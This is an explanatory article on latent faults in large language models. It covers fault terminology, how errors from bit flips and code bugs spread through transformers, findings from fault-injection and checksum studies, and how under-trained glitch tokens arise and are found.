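# Latent errors in large neural networks and the limits of testing for them

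## What a latent error is and where in a language model it can sit

A latent error in a neural network is a defect in the finished system that has no visible effect until a particular input, setting or workload triggers it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, a large set of numbers that an automatic training procedure adjusts until the program fits a set of examples. The largest networks in common use are language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Because language models accept any text as input, testers can try only a tiny fraction of what users will later type, and they may never find a defect that needs an unusual input to trigger it.

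The problem of latent errors is older than neural networks. Engineers who build computers for aircraft and power stations have long had to reason about defects they have not found, and most of the vocabulary for describing such defects comes from them.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, terms that everyday speech treats as interchangeable. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. The wording is cautious because someone has to work backwards from the problem to decide what caused it. Faults can cause errors, and errors can cause failures, but often no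 failure occurs because many errors never reach the output.

A bug in BERT, an early language model from Google, involved a fault, an error and a failure. *Taxonomy of Faults in Attention-Based Neural Networks* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2025) describes the bug, which occurred when developers switched on a particular way of representing word positions and also let the model reuse stored results from text it had already processed. The fault was that the code did not update the positions of new words when more text arrived. The model then mixed information between words in the wrong proportions, which was the error. The failure was the corrupted output, which came with no warning.

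Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant while it produces no error, and they call the input that sets it off an activation pattern. The pattern for the BERT bug requires two settings to be on and a text that arrives in instalments. If either setting is off, the bug never appears. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults that remain in large, complex software also depend on intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests, which occur rarely and are hard to reproduce. Some appear only when the load on the system passes a certain level.

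They use "latent error" for an internal error that nobody has detected, and "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all. People who work on neural networks use "silent" in almost the opposite sense, for an output that looks normal but is wrong. From here on, "latent fault", or "latent error" in everyday terms, means a fault that is present but has not yet produced an observed failure, and "silent failure" means a wrong output with no crash, warning or invalid number.

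Both leave the logs clean, so it is easy to confuse them. But a silent failure has already happened. A user has the wrong text, and a careful enough check of past outputs would find it. A latent fault has, so far as anyone knows, not yet caused a failure, and no amount of rereading old outputs will expose a fault that has never been active. Only new inputs or an inspection of the system itself can do that. (A fault whose only failures were silent ones that nobody caught falls in between. It stays latent, in the sense used here, until someone notices.)

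Jahan and colleagues collected 555 reported faults from 96 software projects and found 292 that were specific to attention, the central operation of modern language models. Of these, 63.8 per cent caused a crash or an error message, 21.9 per cent gave wrong results that only inspection could reveal, and 14.2 per cent showed up only after long operation or under rare conditions of use. The less visible symptoms were about twice as common as in a sample of faults from older kinds of network. These figures probably still understate the share of less visible faults. Crashes are the easiest faults to notice, and the researchers drew on resolved bug reports and forum threads, which exclude any fault that nobody has noticed yet.

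### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that repeats one block of operations dozens of times. Training usually has two stages. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights so that it predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers.

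Suppose that a finished model receives the words "The dog bit the" and has to continue them.

A program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. This text becomes four tokens. "The" and "the" are separate entries in the list. For each entry, the model has a row of numbers, often several thousand, called the token's embedding.

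So far little distinguishes "The dog bit the man" from "The man bit the dog", because both use the same rows in a different order and the next operation compares tokens mainly by content. Position encoding supplies information about the order. Some models add a position-dependent vector to each embedding. Many newer ones rotate certain vectors inside the attention step by an angle that grows with the position.

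Attention is the step in which each token's representation takes in information from other tokens. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve for matching, and values carry the information that moves. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into tables Q, K and V, the formula is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

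The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, which is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. The number of entries in a key is dₖ. Softmax replaces each score x with eˣ and divides by the total, which turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying these weights by V gives a weighted average of the values. A mask removes the scores for later tokens so that words the model has yet to predict can't influence its predictions.

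Suppose, as an invented example, that each key has 64 entries, so √dₖ is 8, and that the query of the final "the" has dot products of 0, 16, 24 and 8 with the keys of the four tokens. Dividing by 8 gives 0, 2, 3 and 1, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.03, 0.24, 0.64 and 0.09. The final "the" therefore takes information mostly from "bit" and some from "dog". Without the division, "bit" would receive more than 99.9 per cent of the weight. Vectors with more entries tend to have larger dot products, and dividing by the square root compensates for that.

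The model adds the result to the token's existing vector (residual addition), so each block contributes a correction to a running total. A feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector separately, and the model adds that result too. The basic version of this layer has two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. In most current designs, a normalisation step before each of these operations rescales the vector to a standard size, which keeps their inputs in a steady range.

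After the last block, the model takes the vector of the final "the", computes a score for every token in its list and applies softmax once more. This gives each possible next token a probability, perhaps 0.4 for "man", 0.1 for "postman" and a tiny but nonzero value for "parliament". A sampler draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, then the process repeats for the next token. To avoid repeating work, the model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which is the store of old results in the BERT bug. The random draw matters for testing because the same prompt can produce a sound answer nine times and a bad one the tenth, with no change in weights or code.

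### Three origins

A latent fault can sit in a language model's learned numbers, in its code, or in the hardware it runs on. The learned numbers make up the embedding table, the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, the feed-forward layers, and the final scoring matrix. The code, which people wrote, includes the tokenizer, the mask, the cache and the sampler, as well as the kernels, which are hand-optimised programs that carry out one operation on a particular chip.

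Training can leave a bad rule in the weights even if every line of code is right. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) lists a familiar case, in which a model writes plausible code that calls software libraries that do not exist. Programmers can implement an operation wrongly, as they did with BERT's cached positions. Hardware can corrupt a number. If a cosmic ray flips the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use, the weight becomes roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸.

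The origin determines the repair. Developers retrain for a learned fault, patch the code for a programming fault, and reload the weights or replace the chip for a hardware fault. But the symptom often reveals little about the origin. A follow-up study, *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), reports that disappointing results after fine-tuning can come from a faulty mask, stale cache entries or wrong position information. It also describes a bug in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators. To gain speed, one routine merged the three matrices for queries, keys and values into one, but left the old three in place. Developers who then fine-tuned the model with LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices, attached the add-ons to the old matrices, which no longer affected the output. Training finished without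 an exception or an invalid number, but the model behaved exactly as before, so the programming fault looked like a failure to learn.

### When an odd output is a fault

The standard of correctness is fairly clear for code and hardware, but less clear for what the network has learned. In code, the attention formula determines which numbers a kernel should produce, up to rounding error. In hardware, a weight in memory should equal the value it had at the end of training.

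Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, compares two small functions. One computes tax deductions, and its description cites the relevant part of the US tax code. The other returns the text spoken in an audio file. Everyone understands the second task, but nobody can write down which output belongs to which recording, which is why developers use machine learning for it. They therefore ask whether such a component works well enough on average for a given purpose, rather than whether it is correct. Kästner notes that 99 per cent accuracy may be exceptionally good for cancer prognosis but terrible for avoiding aircraft collisions.

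Stoica and colleagues divide the missing specification into two parts, a statement of the task and a way to verify a solution. The request "solve x³ − x = 0" provides both, because it states the task exactly and anyone can check a solution by substituting it into the equation. Many requests to a language model provide neither in exact form.

On a strict view, then, an odd output reveals a fault only if it violates a specification. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) takes roughly this view and defines a software bug as a disparity between the defined requirements and what the developers built. This view is attractive because two people with the same specification should reach the same verdict, and because not every wrong guess counts as a fault. But an output can't violate a requirement that nobody wrote. Stoica and colleagues mention a Chevrolet customer service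 chatbot that agreed to sell a late-model car for one dollar, and they propose a rule that sets a minimum price. If no such rule existed at the time, then on the strict view the sale revealed no fault, which seems absurd.

The looser view counts any output that competent users would reject. *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022) comes close to this view by defining a fault as inadequate behaviour of the learned component. Older support comes from Avižienis and colleagues, who judge failure against what a system is for rather than its written description. If a system complies with its specification but still fails its users, the specification itself contained a fault. They accept that failures judged this way can be "subjective and disputable". Kästner adds that complete formal specifications are rare in ordinary software too, so a strict standard applied consistently would excuse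 many conventional bugs.

The loose view also has a problem, because every learned system gets some things wrong, and if each wrong answer is a fault, the word means no more than "inaccurate". *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports that many experts would call misclassification a feature of machine learning and not a bug. It also warns that presenting such errors as unavoidable may make it harder to assign blame for the harm. Calling something "only low accuracy" is therefore not neutral either.

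From here on, a failure is any output that competent users would reject for the purpose at hand. The strict standard, which counts only outputs prohibited in writing, would exclude much of what goes wrong in language models, including the invented libraries, even though a bad answer is just as harmful to someone who acts on it. Who judges the outputs during a test, and how reliably, is a separate problem. A fault is a cause of failures, but not every failure need have its own fault. To claim a fault, someone should be able to identify a condition, such as a token, a text length, a setting or a load, under which failures become much more frequent than elsewhere. A speech recogniser that mishears one word in a hundred, whoever is talking, is merely inaccurate. Kästner imagines a transcription company with good average results and a customer who complains that its transcripts of speakers of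 African American vernacular are barely intelligible. This is a fault because the failures are concentrated in one group of speakers, and the average hides it. Failures that look scattered may also turn out to share a trigger, and once someone finds it, what seemed to be low accuracy becomes a fault that developers can try to repair.

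## How an error spreads or fades inside the network

A fault causes a failure only if the error it produces survives every computation between the fault and the text the user reads. In a transformer, the error can pass through dozens of blocks for the current token and then through the same blocks again for every later token. Some operations shrink the error and others enlarge it.

Most of the evidence comes from fault injection, in which researchers deliberately corrupt a number and compare the output with that of a clean run. They usually imitate soft errors, which are temporary hardware faults that flip a bit without damaging the chip. The results apply in part to software mistakes, such as those in masks and caches, because the wrong numbers they produce pass through the same operations. They don't apply fully because a software mistake recurs whenever the conditions that trigger it do,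 whereas a soft error happens once, at random.

### What shrinks an error and what enlarges it

Residual addition limits the damage one block can do, because a block only adds its correction to what is already there. If block 10 produces a wrong correction of ordinary size, the total still contains the embedding and the nine earlier corrections, so block 11 receives a vector that is mostly right. However, addition doesn't remove anything, so an enormous wrong correction stays in the total and outweighs the rest.

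Saturating functions, whose output levels off as the input grows, also absorb errors. Softmax can't give a token a weight above 1, so if a token already receives nearly all the attention, a further increase in its score has almost no effect. Many feed-forward layers use SiLU, a function that turns strongly negative numbers into almost zero, so it erases a large negative error but lets a large positive one through. Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the token with the highest score, has a similar effect, because an error that shifts all the scores a little doesn't change the choice if the same token stays on top.

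Matrix multiplication can make an error fade or spread. Each output entry is a sum of thousands of products, so a small error in one input entry hardly changes it. But each input entry contributes to many output entries, so an error that starts in one entry soon affects the whole vector.

How many tokens an error reaches depends on where it starts. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) traces two bit flips in the same feed-forward layer. When the flip was in a weight, the error appeared at the same position in every token's vector, because all tokens share the weights, and the next layer spread it to all positions. When the flip was in a single computed result, the error spread across only one token's vector, and the next normalisation step masked it.

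Attention can carry an error from one token to others. In *ATTNChecker*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) put infinite and invalid values into four small language models. An infinite entry in one token's query ruined only that token's results, but an infinite entry in a key also ruined the results of other tokens. This happened because attention compares each key with many queries, and softmax then divides by a total that includes the bad score.

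### How one bit turns 0.5 into 32,768

Computers store fractions in a binary version of scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent and a string of digits. In float16, a common 16-bit format, five bits hold the exponent, which is stored as 15 more than its true value. The number 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its exponent field holds 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits gives 11110, which is 30. The true exponent is now 15, so 0.5 has become 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

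Bfloat16 has eight exponent bits and an offset of 127, so the exponent field for 0.5 is 01111110 (126). Flipping the top bit of that field gives 11111110 (254), which turns 0.5 into 2¹²⁷, the earlier figure of about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the last bit of the number has little effect by comparison. In float16, it changes 0.5 to about 0.5005.

Suppose the 32,768 replaces one entry in a token's vector of 4,096 entries, all of which previously had size 1. Many current models use root-mean-square normalisation, which divides every entry by the square root of the mean of the squared entries. The flip raises that mean from 1 to about 262,145, and so raises the divisor from 1 to about 512. Normalisation then shrinks the corrupted entry from 32,768 to about 64 and the other entries from 1 to about 0.002.

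Normalisation limits the corrupted entry to the square root of the number of entries, which is 64 here, however large the entry was before. But it also leaves the other 4,095 entries, which carried the information about the token, about 500 times too small. If the corrupted entry is 1.7 × 10³⁸, its square overflows to infinity even in 32-bit arithmetic, and dividing by infinity turns every entry into zero.

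In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-2 withstood flips slightly better than a much larger Qwen3 model. They suggest that GPT-2 benefits from an older kind of normalisation, which also subtracts the mean. They didn't test this by swapping the two kinds, and the worked example gives the idea little support, because subtracting the mean of about 9 would still leave the corrupted entry at about 64.

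Their evidence on bit positions is stronger. They flipped bits in the 32-bit registers where a graphics processor (GPU) keeps its working numbers. Flipping the top exponent bit caused silent wrong outputs in 23.4 per cent of trials on GPT-2 and 24.2 per cent on Llama 3.2. Flipping low-order bits did so in less than 1 per cent of trials in every model. Flipping the sign bit, which is next to the top exponent bit, did far less harm because it leaves the number's size unchanged.

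### Where language models are most fragile

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) introduces LLMFI, a tool that flips a chosen bit at a chosen place and moment while a language model writes its answer. The paper applies it to three openly available models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights: Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek's 7B chat model and Google's Gemma 7B. The thirteen tasks were nine multiple-choice tests, two sets of maths problems and two sets of programming problems. Each trial in the main experiment flipped one bit at a random location, either in a weight, to imitate a memory fault, or in an intermediate result, to imitate a computation fault. The models ran in float16 with greedy decoding, so the same prompt always produced the same answer when no bit was flipped.

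Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on the multiple-choice tests and 5.01 points on the maths and programming tasks. Every trial contained a fault, so these figures measure the harm a flip does once it has happened, not how often a user would encounter one.

The timing of the flip made a large difference. On the multiple-choice tests, the first token is the answer, so faults after it had almost no effect. Computation faults during the first token did the most harm. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they reduced Phi's accuracy from 84.00 to 79.35 per cent, while memory faults at the same point reduced it to 83.11 per cent.

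Huang and colleagues conclude that the first token is less sensitive to memory faults, but their results support this only for multiple choice. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, memory faults at the first token reduced the three models' average accuracy from 42.43 to 37.43 per cent, while computation faults reduced it to 38.48. A memory fault leaves a weight corrupted while the model writes the rest of the program, whereas a computation fault corrupts an intermediate result only once.

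Flipping the top exponent bit again did the most damage. When the researchers flipped it while Phi was processing BoolQ questions, accuracy fell to 62.79 per cent, but it stayed above 80 per cent when they flipped any other bit. Models using quantised integers (weights rounded to a small set of whole numbers) recovered best, followed by those using float16, float32 and bfloat16. Integers have no exponent, so a flip can't change their size as much. Float32 has as many exponent bits as bfloat16, but a random flip hits the top one only once in 32 times instead of once in 16, which may be why float32 ranks higher.

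The depth of the fault mattered less than the paper's summary suggests. Huang and colleagues report that accuracy is stable when a fault hits an early or middle block and degrades when it hits one of the last three or four, where few later operations remain to correct it. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Phi scored 85.20 per cent without faults, between 81.26 and 82.21 with faults in the first 29 blocks, and about 80.3 with faults in the last three. Faults in the first 29 blocks therefore lowered the score by about three to four points, and faults in the last three lowered it by only a point or two more, so the later operations correct only part of the error.

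The down-projection was the most fragile part of the last block. A feed-forward layer first expands each token's vector, in Phi from 3,072 entries to 16,384, and the down-projection then compresses it to its original size. On BoolQ, faults in the down-projection lowered the three models' scores by between 7 and 10 points, while the expanding step was the most robust part of the block. The researchers infer that expansion dilutes an error over many entries and that compression concentrates it. This is plausible, but the steps also differ in where their output goes. The down-projection's output is added directly to the running total, while the expansion's output first passes through a nonlinear function and another multiplication. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

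Bit flips in the key-value cache lowered ARC scores by only 0.23 to 0.78 points, and it made little difference whether they hit keys or values. But the layer made a large difference in Phi, where accuracy was 82.50 per cent with flips in layer 8's cache and 73.33 per cent with flips in layer 9's. Huang and colleagues suspect that some layers gather more of the context than others, but they have not established why neighbouring layers differ so much.

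Server memory often repairs single flipped bits, so the researchers also flipped two bits in the same weight. Phi averaged 63.97 per cent over all thirteen tasks with one flip and 61.92 per cent with two.

The evidence is divided on whether mixture-of-experts models tolerate faults better than ordinary models. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward layers, called experts. A fault in an unused expert has no effect. Huang and colleagues compared Phi-3.5-mini with a mixture-of-experts model from the same series. When a memory fault occurred while the model was processing a BoolQ prompt, the mixture-of-experts model lost 1.50 points and the ordinary model lost 2.33. The two were about equally sensitive to computation faults.

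Sun and colleagues flipped two bits at a time in a pair of Llama-based models and found the mixture-of-experts model slightly more fragile than the other on multiple-choice tests but sturdier when writing text. They attribute the fragility to errors that reach the router and send tokens to the wrong experts. When they flipped bits in the router itself, the choice of experts changed in 78.6 per cent of trials, and 47.4 per cent of those trials produced at least one different token. Each study compared only one pair of models, so neither is enough to draw a conclusion about mixture-of-experts models in general.

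### What average accuracy hides

Sun and colleagues disagree that losses of a few points show language models to be robust. They measured a similar average loss over more than 13 million injections, 2.28 per cent relative to clean performance. But when they read the outputs, they found that some answers were visibly distorted, with repeated or meaningless tokens, while others were fluent but contained wrong information.

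On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, memory faults distorted 13.28 per cent of outputs, while computation faults distorted about 1 per cent. In most of the settings tested, fluent wrong answers were the more common kind of error. In one example, a bit flip changed a plus sign to a minus sign in the second line of a calculation, and the model carried the wrong figure through to its final answer. A reader could easily accept this answer, but would immediately reject a page of repeated tokens.

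Gains can also cancel losses in an average. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat false claims, some faults raised accuracy, presumably by luck. Results also varied widely across tasks. The worst loss was 13.09 per cent, for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with memory faults.

Tests that flip bits only in weights and intermediate results also miss crashes. The registers that Chai and colleagues corrupted hold memory addresses as well as numbers, and a wrong address often crashes the program. Depending on the model, roughly 15 to 30 per cent of runs with one flipped bit ended in a crash or a wrong output, and more than 90 per cent of the crashes came from illegal memory accesses. Crashes are easier to notice than silent failures, in which the program finishes but gives a wrong output. Of 200 silent failures that the researchers examined, 178 came from wrong numbers and 22 from wrong addresses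 that were still legal.

### Checksums and other protections

A small extra calculation can detect errors in matrix multiplication. Multiplying a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by a table with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives a table with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), whose columns add up to 62 and 72. Adding up the columns of the first table, which gives (4, 6), and multiplying that row by the second table produces the same totals with less work. If a fault turns 43 into 47, the first column of the result adds up to 66, which no longer matches the 62 from the shortcut.

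A second checksum locates the error. It multiplies each row by its row number before adding, so the first column should give 19 + 2 × 43 = 105 but now gives 113. Dividing this discrepancy of 8 by the earlier discrepancy of 4 gives 2, so the error is in row 2, and subtracting 4 corrects it.

The division fails if the corrupted entry is infinite, so ATTNChecker, the method Liang and colleagues propose, searches for the extreme entry instead and rebuilds it from intact values. It also checks at several points inside attention, before an error can spread beyond one row or column, because it can't repair wider damage. Without protection, an infinite entry in the value table made training impossible in every trial, while a very large finite entry did so in only 1.0 to 6.3 per cent of trials. ATTNChecker corrected every extreme error the researchers injected and slowed training by about 7 per cent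 on average. They injected one fault at a time, only into attention, and used models such as BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards.

Huang and colleagues propose four protections for models in use.

| Protection | Reported benefit | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checksums on multiplications that keep or reduce the vector's size | Recover 80 to 90 per cent of the lost accuracy | Checks on 31 to 32 per cent of the multiplication work |
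| Producing the first token twice and comparing | Detects 82.2 per cent of harmful computation faults | First token arrives 3.4 per cent later |
| 8-bit integers in the down-projection | Phi's accuracy on ARC with faults rises from 81.76 to 83.01 per cent | Its clean accuracy falls from 85.20 to 84.39 per cent |
| Ten worked examples in the prompt instead of none | Phi's accuracy on ARC with faults rises from 78.46 to 81.76 per cent | Longer prompts |

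The paper calls both the 80 to 90 per cent and the 82.2 per cent "fault coverage", but they can't be compared directly because the checksum figure is a share of lost accuracy and the other is a share of harmful trials. The figure for the checksum's extra computation is an estimate from counting operations. Generating the first token twice fails mainly when a fault has already corrupted the key-value cache, because both runs read the same cache and can produce the same wrong token.

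Switching to 8-bit integers does not seem worthwhile for most users. On ARC, it lowers the score by 0.81 points on clean runs and raises it by 1.25 points on faulty ones, so it helps overall only if a fault hits about 40 per cent of runs or more.

### Faulty machines in training

Injected bit flips stand in for real hardware faults, which may behave differently. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they returned wrong results without warning. Such silent data corruption usually comes from a latent hardware defect that causes errors only under certain conditions or after enough wear. The researchers trained identical models on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, and fixed the order of every operation so that any difference had to come from the hardware.

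Most of the differences between faulty and healthy machines were small. The gradient determines how training adjusts the weights, and its error was at most 5.1 per cent of its size. During pretraining, the loss, the measure of prediction error that developers watch, was almost identical on faulty and healthy machines, even though their weights drifted steadily apart. One machine worked perfectly for the first 450 steps before its weights also began to drift.

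The drift often did no visible harm. After fine-tuning on question-answering tasks, most models from faulty machines were about as accurate as the model from the healthy one, and they disagreed with it no more than a model that had seen the same data in a different order. But on CosmosQA, a reading comprehension task, the loss spiked on three machines. Two recovered because the spike came in the middle of training. On the third it came near the end, and the finished model scored 0 per cent, compared with 90.79 per cent on the healthy machine.

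Ma and colleagues also tried checksums, which flagged errors frequently on one machine and rarely or never on the others. ATTNChecker may have had a perfect record because Liang and colleagues injected extreme values. Smaller errors are harder to catch, since a checksum has to ignore small discrepancies, which rounding also produces. Ma and colleagues also ran their checksum test in float32, because the theory behind the checksum doesn't hold in bfloat16, the format of the other measurements. The machines may not have made the same errors in both formats. Ma and colleagues suggest that repeating part of the computation may be the best way to detect such errors reliably.

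The measurements also affected how often the faults occurred. Comparing results after every operation left the processors idle more of the time, which can remove the load that triggers a fault. One machine that produced wrong gradients at every step under light monitoring rarely made an error under close monitoring.

The damping in these models is an unintended by-product of their design. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, asked whether training could improve it. They trained thousands of transformers, with up to about 930 million weights each, while randomly setting small groups of numbers in the matrix multiplications to zero. For each model, they calculated the size of an ordinary, fault-free model with the same prediction error. A hypothetical model with 100 million weights that predicts only as well as an ordinary one with 60 million has a useful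 capacity of 60 per cent.

As the fault-trained models grew, their useful capacity first fell and then, beyond a certain size, rose again. Conventionally trained models deteriorated quickly under the same faults, and at high fault rates more training data could make them worse. Fault tolerance held only up to roughly the fault rate used in training, and it required more training data. The experiment used zeros to imitate a chip that detects its own errors and discards the results, so it doesn't cover an undetected error such as a value of 32,768. McCourt and colleagues conjecture that models of commercial size would also tolerate faults.

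### Small mistakes over many steps

Once an error changes a token, the model uses the wrong token as input for everything that follows. Mistakes that have nothing to do with hardware can build up in the same way. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the model gets each step wrong 1 per cent of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. The chance that all 100 steps succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For 1,000 steps it is about 0.004 per cent. If this argument is right, long tasks will almost always fail unless the error rate per step is very small.

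A model can correct some of its mistakes. If it errs on 1 per cent of steps but corrects nine errors in ten, only 0.1 per cent of steps leave a lasting mistake. Its chance of success over 100 steps then rises from 37 per cent to about 90 per cent (0.999¹⁰⁰). At 1,000 steps the chance is back to 37 per cent, so correction makes the feasible task about ten times longer but doesn't remove the problem.

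The argument also assumes that every step of every task carries the same risk. Suppose instead that each step fails 20 per cent of the time in 5 per cent of tasks, and that the model makes no mistakes in the others. The average is still 1 per cent per step, but 95 per cent of tasks now succeed. A latent fault would cluster errors in this way, because its failures are concentrated where its trigger occurs. We therefore can't predict success on long tasks from the average error rate per step unless we also know how the errors are distributed.

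Fault injection provides only indirect evidence on this. Huang and colleagues took one GSM8K problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth step between the 4th and the 64th token. Accuracy stayed near 100 per cent at most of these steps but dropped by up to 10 per cent at two of them. The researchers think that such critical tokens are often numbers in a calculation, and they saw the same pattern in other problems. If only a few steps in a hundred matter, the simple formula is too pessimistic. Chai and colleagues found a similar overestimate when they added up the weighted vulnerabilities of GPU instructions to estimate a model's overall vulnerability. The result tended to be too high, by as much as 29 per cent, which they attribute to dependence between instructions. Neither study measures whether a model's own reasoning mistakes are independent.

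There is better evidence that models can recover. Sun and colleagues report that models withstand faults better on reasoning tasks when they write out intermediate steps, because they can then recover from corrupted tokens. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and drops those that become improbable, also helped two fine-tuned models, but the gain for the other models was not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues found that models recovered more often from later faults than from early ones, which may have set the direction of the whole answer.

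The studies disagree about mathematics, where a single wrong figure should do the most damage. Sun and colleagues found the largest average loss of any task, 3.85 per cent, on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Chai and colleagues found GSM8K to be one of the less affected tasks, but they used only GSM8K problems that the model reliably solved when there were no faults.

None of these results gives a correction rate for the formula, and nine in ten is only an illustration. Recovering from a temporary hardware fault is also easier than recovering from a learned one. After a hardware fault corrupts a single computation, the next step still runs on sound weights and can detect that a figure is implausible. A learned fault is in the weights themselves, so any check the model runs uses the same weights that produced the mistake.

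## Input embeddings that were barely trained

The embedding table is the easiest place to look for a learned fault, because each row belongs to one token and a tester can check the rows one by one. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a user asks a model about "fort awesome" and gets a description of a library of icons. When the user omits the space, the model describes a game about building forts. The tokenizer turns "fortawesome" into a single token, which the model handles badly. Researchers call such entries glitch tokens, and many of them have embeddings that training barely changed.

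### How a token misses its training

Developers build the token lists of most language models with byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single bytes, finds the most common adjacent pair of tokens in a sample of text, adds the merged pair to the list, and repeats until the list is long enough. The sample is usually smaller than the text on which the model later trains, and it may come from a different source, because developers often reuse an existing tokenizer. A string that was common in the sample can therefore be almost absent from the training text.

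One document can be enough to create a token. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a family of programming models, to a single document that repeats garbled Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. Merging also leaves intermediate fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has a token for the username "TheNitromeFan" and another for "TheNitrome", a fragment used to build it. Whenever the full name appears, the tokenizer uses the longer token, so the shorter one's embedding is hardly trained.

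At each training step, the model looks up only the rows for the tokens in the current batch, so the gradient is zero for every other row. If a token never appears in training, gradient updates never change the small random values its row started with. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. If each step shrinks the row by 0.003 per cent (an invented figure), it has about 5 per cent of its original length after 100,000 steps. When a user types the token, the model receives a short vector of random values. The first normalisation step may rescale this vector to the usual size, but this adds no information.

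The final scoring matrix also has a row for each token, but training changes those rows even when the token is absent. Let h be the vector after the last block, pᵢ the probability the model gives to token i, and yᵢ a number that is 1 if token i really came next and 0 if it didn't. The gradient for token i's row is then:

(pᵢ − yᵢ) h

For a token that never comes next, yᵢ is always 0, so every step pushes its row slightly away from h. These tokens all receive similar pushes, so their rows end up pointing in a similar direction, which gives the tokens very low scores.

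Some models save memory by using one matrix for both input and output embeddings, an arrangement known as tied embeddings. Training then changes an absent token's input vector from its random starting value, shaping it to stop the model from writing the token. The resulting vectors are much the same for all absent tokens, so the model has little information to distinguish them.

### The discovery, and a test based on the weights

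Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins made the problem widely known in a 2023 blog post named after the token "SolidGoldMagikarp". They found tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3 that lay near the centre of the embedding space and that the models could not repeat correctly. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) credits them with the first systematic account.

Land and Bartolo turned this discovery into an automatic search with three stages. They first convert each token to text and back, and set aside any that come back as a different token, because no ordinary input can produce them. They also set aside tokens that contain only part of a character, because they can't easily write test prompts for them.

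The next stage ranks the remaining tokens by their weights. For models with separate input and output matrices, the indicator is simply the length of the input row, since weight decay leaves untrained rows near zero. For models with tied embeddings, the researchers choose some tokens that are almost certainly untrained, such as reserved placeholders, and average their rows to get a reference vector u. They then calculate each row's cosine distance from it:

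distance of token i = 1 − (Eᵢ · u) / (‖Eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

Here Eᵢ is the token's row and ‖Eᵢ‖ is its length. A distance near 0 means the row points the same way as the rows of unused tokens.

In the last stage, Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens on the model with three prompts. One shows a device that repeats its input, with many examples of the token going in and coming out. Another shows an assistant that explains phrases in a fixed form of words, and the third repeats the token over and over. Any normal token should be very likely to come next. They confirm a token as under-trained only if its probability is below 1 per cent in all three.

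Confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1 and 1 per cent of a model's vocabulary, but Qwen1.5 32B had 2,450, or 1.6 per cent, and GPT-NeoX 20B had only ten. GPT-NeoX's developers built its tokenizer from the same dataset they used to train the model. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, uses the same tokenizer with different training data and had about 175. This comparison is good evidence for the mismatch explanation, although the two models also differ in other ways. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed token in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2.

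Because OLMo's training data are public, Land and Bartolo could also compare the indicators with how often each token occurred in the data. The indicators correlated strongly with frequency, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. They also ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens and found 191 under-trained ones. The 2 per cent shortlist had missed about one in twelve of these. They warn that the strict threshold also rejects some tokens that can cause trouble in ordinary use.

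### What a recall of 63 per cent leaves behind

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, identified glitch tokens from models' behaviour instead of their weights. They gave seven models three tasks for each token: repeat it, spell it with hyphens, and count its characters. A token that failed any task counted as a glitch token. The researchers found 7,895 glitch tokens among the 182,517 tokens in the models' three tokenizers.

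These tokens tended to lie close together in the embedding space, so Li and colleagues built a tool, GlitchHunter, that looks for clusters. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, divides the resulting graph into tightly connected groups, and tests 5 per cent of the tokens in each group. It keeps the groups whose samples contain enough failures, regroups their tokens, and repeats the process until the set stops shrinking.

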